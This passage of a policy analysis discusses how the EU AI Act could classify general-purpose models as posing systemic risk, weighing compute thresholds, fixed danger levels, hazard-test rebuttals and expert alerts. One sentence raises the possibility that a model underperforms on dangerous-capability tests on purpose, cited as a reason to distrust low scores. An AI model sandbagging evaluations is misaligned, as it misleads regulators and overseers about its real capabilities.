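The more serious difficulty is that the courts might read "equivalent" capabilities as overall ability. Hazard tests could then support a designation only for models already close to the frontier, and the distilled hacking model would not qualify. The Commission could try its broader reading on a model that is fairly capable in general and clearly dangerous in one field, because that decision would not depend entirely on how the courts read "equivalent".

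### A danger level that does not move

The EU could borrow the idea behind OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline and set a level of danger at which a model stays in the systemic-risk class, however capable the most advanced models become. For example, the class might keep covering any general-purpose model that gives novices meaningful help in producing a known pathogen.

The Act does not permit classifying models by danger levels alone, because both routes in Article 51(1) depend on a comparison with the most advanced models. The first does so through the definition of high-impact capabilities, and the second by requiring capabilities or impact "equivalent" to those in the first. Legislators would have to add a third route, perhaps with the danger levels listed in an annex that the Commission could update.

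A delegated act might achieve part of this. When the Commission raises the compute threshold, it could keep the old one for models already on the market. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then stay in the systemic-risk class after the threshold rose to 10^26, unless its provider rebutted the presumption. This would protect against a sudden loss of coverage, but coverage would depend on a model's age rather than its danger. A provider could also argue that Article 51(3) lets the Commission update thresholds but not preserve old ones.

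The main drawback is that the class would keep growing. If 15 models entered each year and none left, the AI Office would supervise 75 after five years, above the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues considered a sensible target. Counting every version from one pre-training run as a single model would slow the growth but not stop it.

A model should not leave the class automatically whenever more capable models are released. A critic could argue that the duties lose their point once the same help is freely available elsewhere, but that is a good reason only to let the model leave eventually.

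If the level were fixed, providers would therefore need a way to get a model out of the class. The provider could show that equivalent help is widely available, or that defences have improved enough to make the help much less dangerous. Article 52(5) already lets a provider ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if the provider has "objective, detailed and new reasons". Legislators could extend that procedure to models that stay in the class because of a fixed danger level.

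### Hazard evidence as a way out of the class

Under the two US executive orders, a model without the named danger falls outside the definition. The EU could reach a similar result by keeping the presumption but letting providers take a model out of the class if tests show it lacks the dangerous skills. Article 52(2) already lets providers make this argument, so the Commission would only need to issue guidelines on what evidence it accepts. The guidelines could require test results for each of the Code's four specified risks, with filters off. Providers could also have to report refusals separately and describe the tools the testers used.

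But hazard evidence would be the wrong main ground for most providers likely to apply. A mid-sized developer with a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model well behind the leaders can make its case with cheap general benchmarks. The provider of the hypothetical model C, which scored 0.32 against a cut-off of 0.99, would have a strong argument without testing the model for weapons capabilities. If the Commission required hazard evidence, leaving the class would become more expensive for the companies that France and Germany want to help.

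The proposal is more useful for a model that is near the frontier in general but lacks dangerous skills, perhaps because of deliberate choices about training data, as with the Beam model. The Commission's published position doesn't make clear how such a model would be treated. To contest its classification, a provider must show that the model presents no systemic risks "even without implemented safety and security measures". Filtering the data is a safety measure, but the resulting model lacks the skill, rather than having it and refusing to use it.

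The Commission could resolve this in guidelines by borrowing a test from Biden's order, which also covered models that users could easily modify to become dangerous. It could treat missing knowledge as a "specific characteristic" if independent testers cannot restore the skill by fine-tuning within a stated budget, such as €10,000. This would give developers a reason to leave dangerous material out of their training data, which the parity test does not currently do.

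The objection to this route is that a model can pass tests for four listed dangers and still pose another. Low scores are also weak evidence, particularly if a model might underperform on purpose. The word "exceptionally" supports a cautious response. For a frontier model to leave the class, the provider would have to supply hazard evidence and also explain why the model's design makes other large-scale harms unlikely.

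The Commission can also limit the damage from a mistake. According to its published answers, its decision may take uncertainty into account and set conditions for a later reassessment. For example, it could accept a rebuttal only until the provider releases a substantially stronger version of its model.

Few leading models would qualify on these terms. A provider that proved its model useless for hacking would still have to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, because a model is either in the class or out of it. A company whose model is safe in only one field already gets some relief from a low tier under the Code.

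### A cheap line for scope, dangers for escalation

The EU's system already comes close to combining the states' compute threshold with the escalation thresholds in developers' frameworks. The compute presumption largely determines which models are classified as posing systemic risk, and the Code's risk tiers apply afterwards.

To complete the change, the Commission would stop trying to score parity for every model. It would keep the compute line current, perhaps aiming to cover the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues suggest, and spend its testing budget on models already in the class. Moving the line takes a delegated act. The Council of the EU expected such updates when it negotiated the Act in 2023, and its compromise text let the Commission update benchmarks as the market and technology changed. Making the line conclusive, as it is in California, would require legislators to change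 Articles 51 and 52. There is little reason to go that far, since a provider can rebut the classification of a weak model and the Commission can designate a strong one that falls below the line.

A revenue condition like California's would help smaller companies more directly than a higher compute threshold. But it would need new legislation, and it would exempt a start-up with a leading model from assessing systemic risk.

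The Code's named dangers would have more effect if the Code set common levels for them instead of letting each signatory choose its own. A revised Code could set a minimum level, such as the ability to carry out an entire attack on a well-defended network without human help. Companies whose models or safeguards do not fit the common scale would then have less flexibility, and the scale would need frequent revision as tests become too easy.

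A minimum in the Code would still not bind every provider, because signing is optional. The European Union's amending regulation removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act, on the grounds that they have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. A minimum that bound every provider would probably need new legislation.

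This design has the weakness that Newsom identified in SB 1047, which is that small models can be dangerous too. The distilled hacking model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a higher threshold would leave it even further below. The Commission's method of counting compute contributes to this gap, because providers must include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data but not the compute that trained the model that generated it. If the Commission counted the training compute of a parent model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the distilled model would be above the threshold, much as New York's original act would have covered it. However, a harmless customer-service model trained on a few thousand of the same parent's answers would also be above the threshold.

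Expert alerts are a more precise remedy. The panel can report a small general-purpose model that poses a concrete danger, and the Commission can then investigate and consider designating it. But someone has to notice the danger first, possibly after release, and the outcome also depends on the disputed meaning of "equivalent". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring, so the Office would have to keep testing some models below the threshold. Specialised biology models would not be covered until legislators extended the rules beyond general-purpose models.

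A scope test that is easy to apply also works only if the reported figures are accurate. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about both compute and evaluation results. Compute is easier to verify because cloud companies' records could expose an implausible figure. To check whether a company has placed its model in the right danger tier, the AI Office would need access to the model, testers who know the field, and enough time to repeat at least the tests the company relied on.
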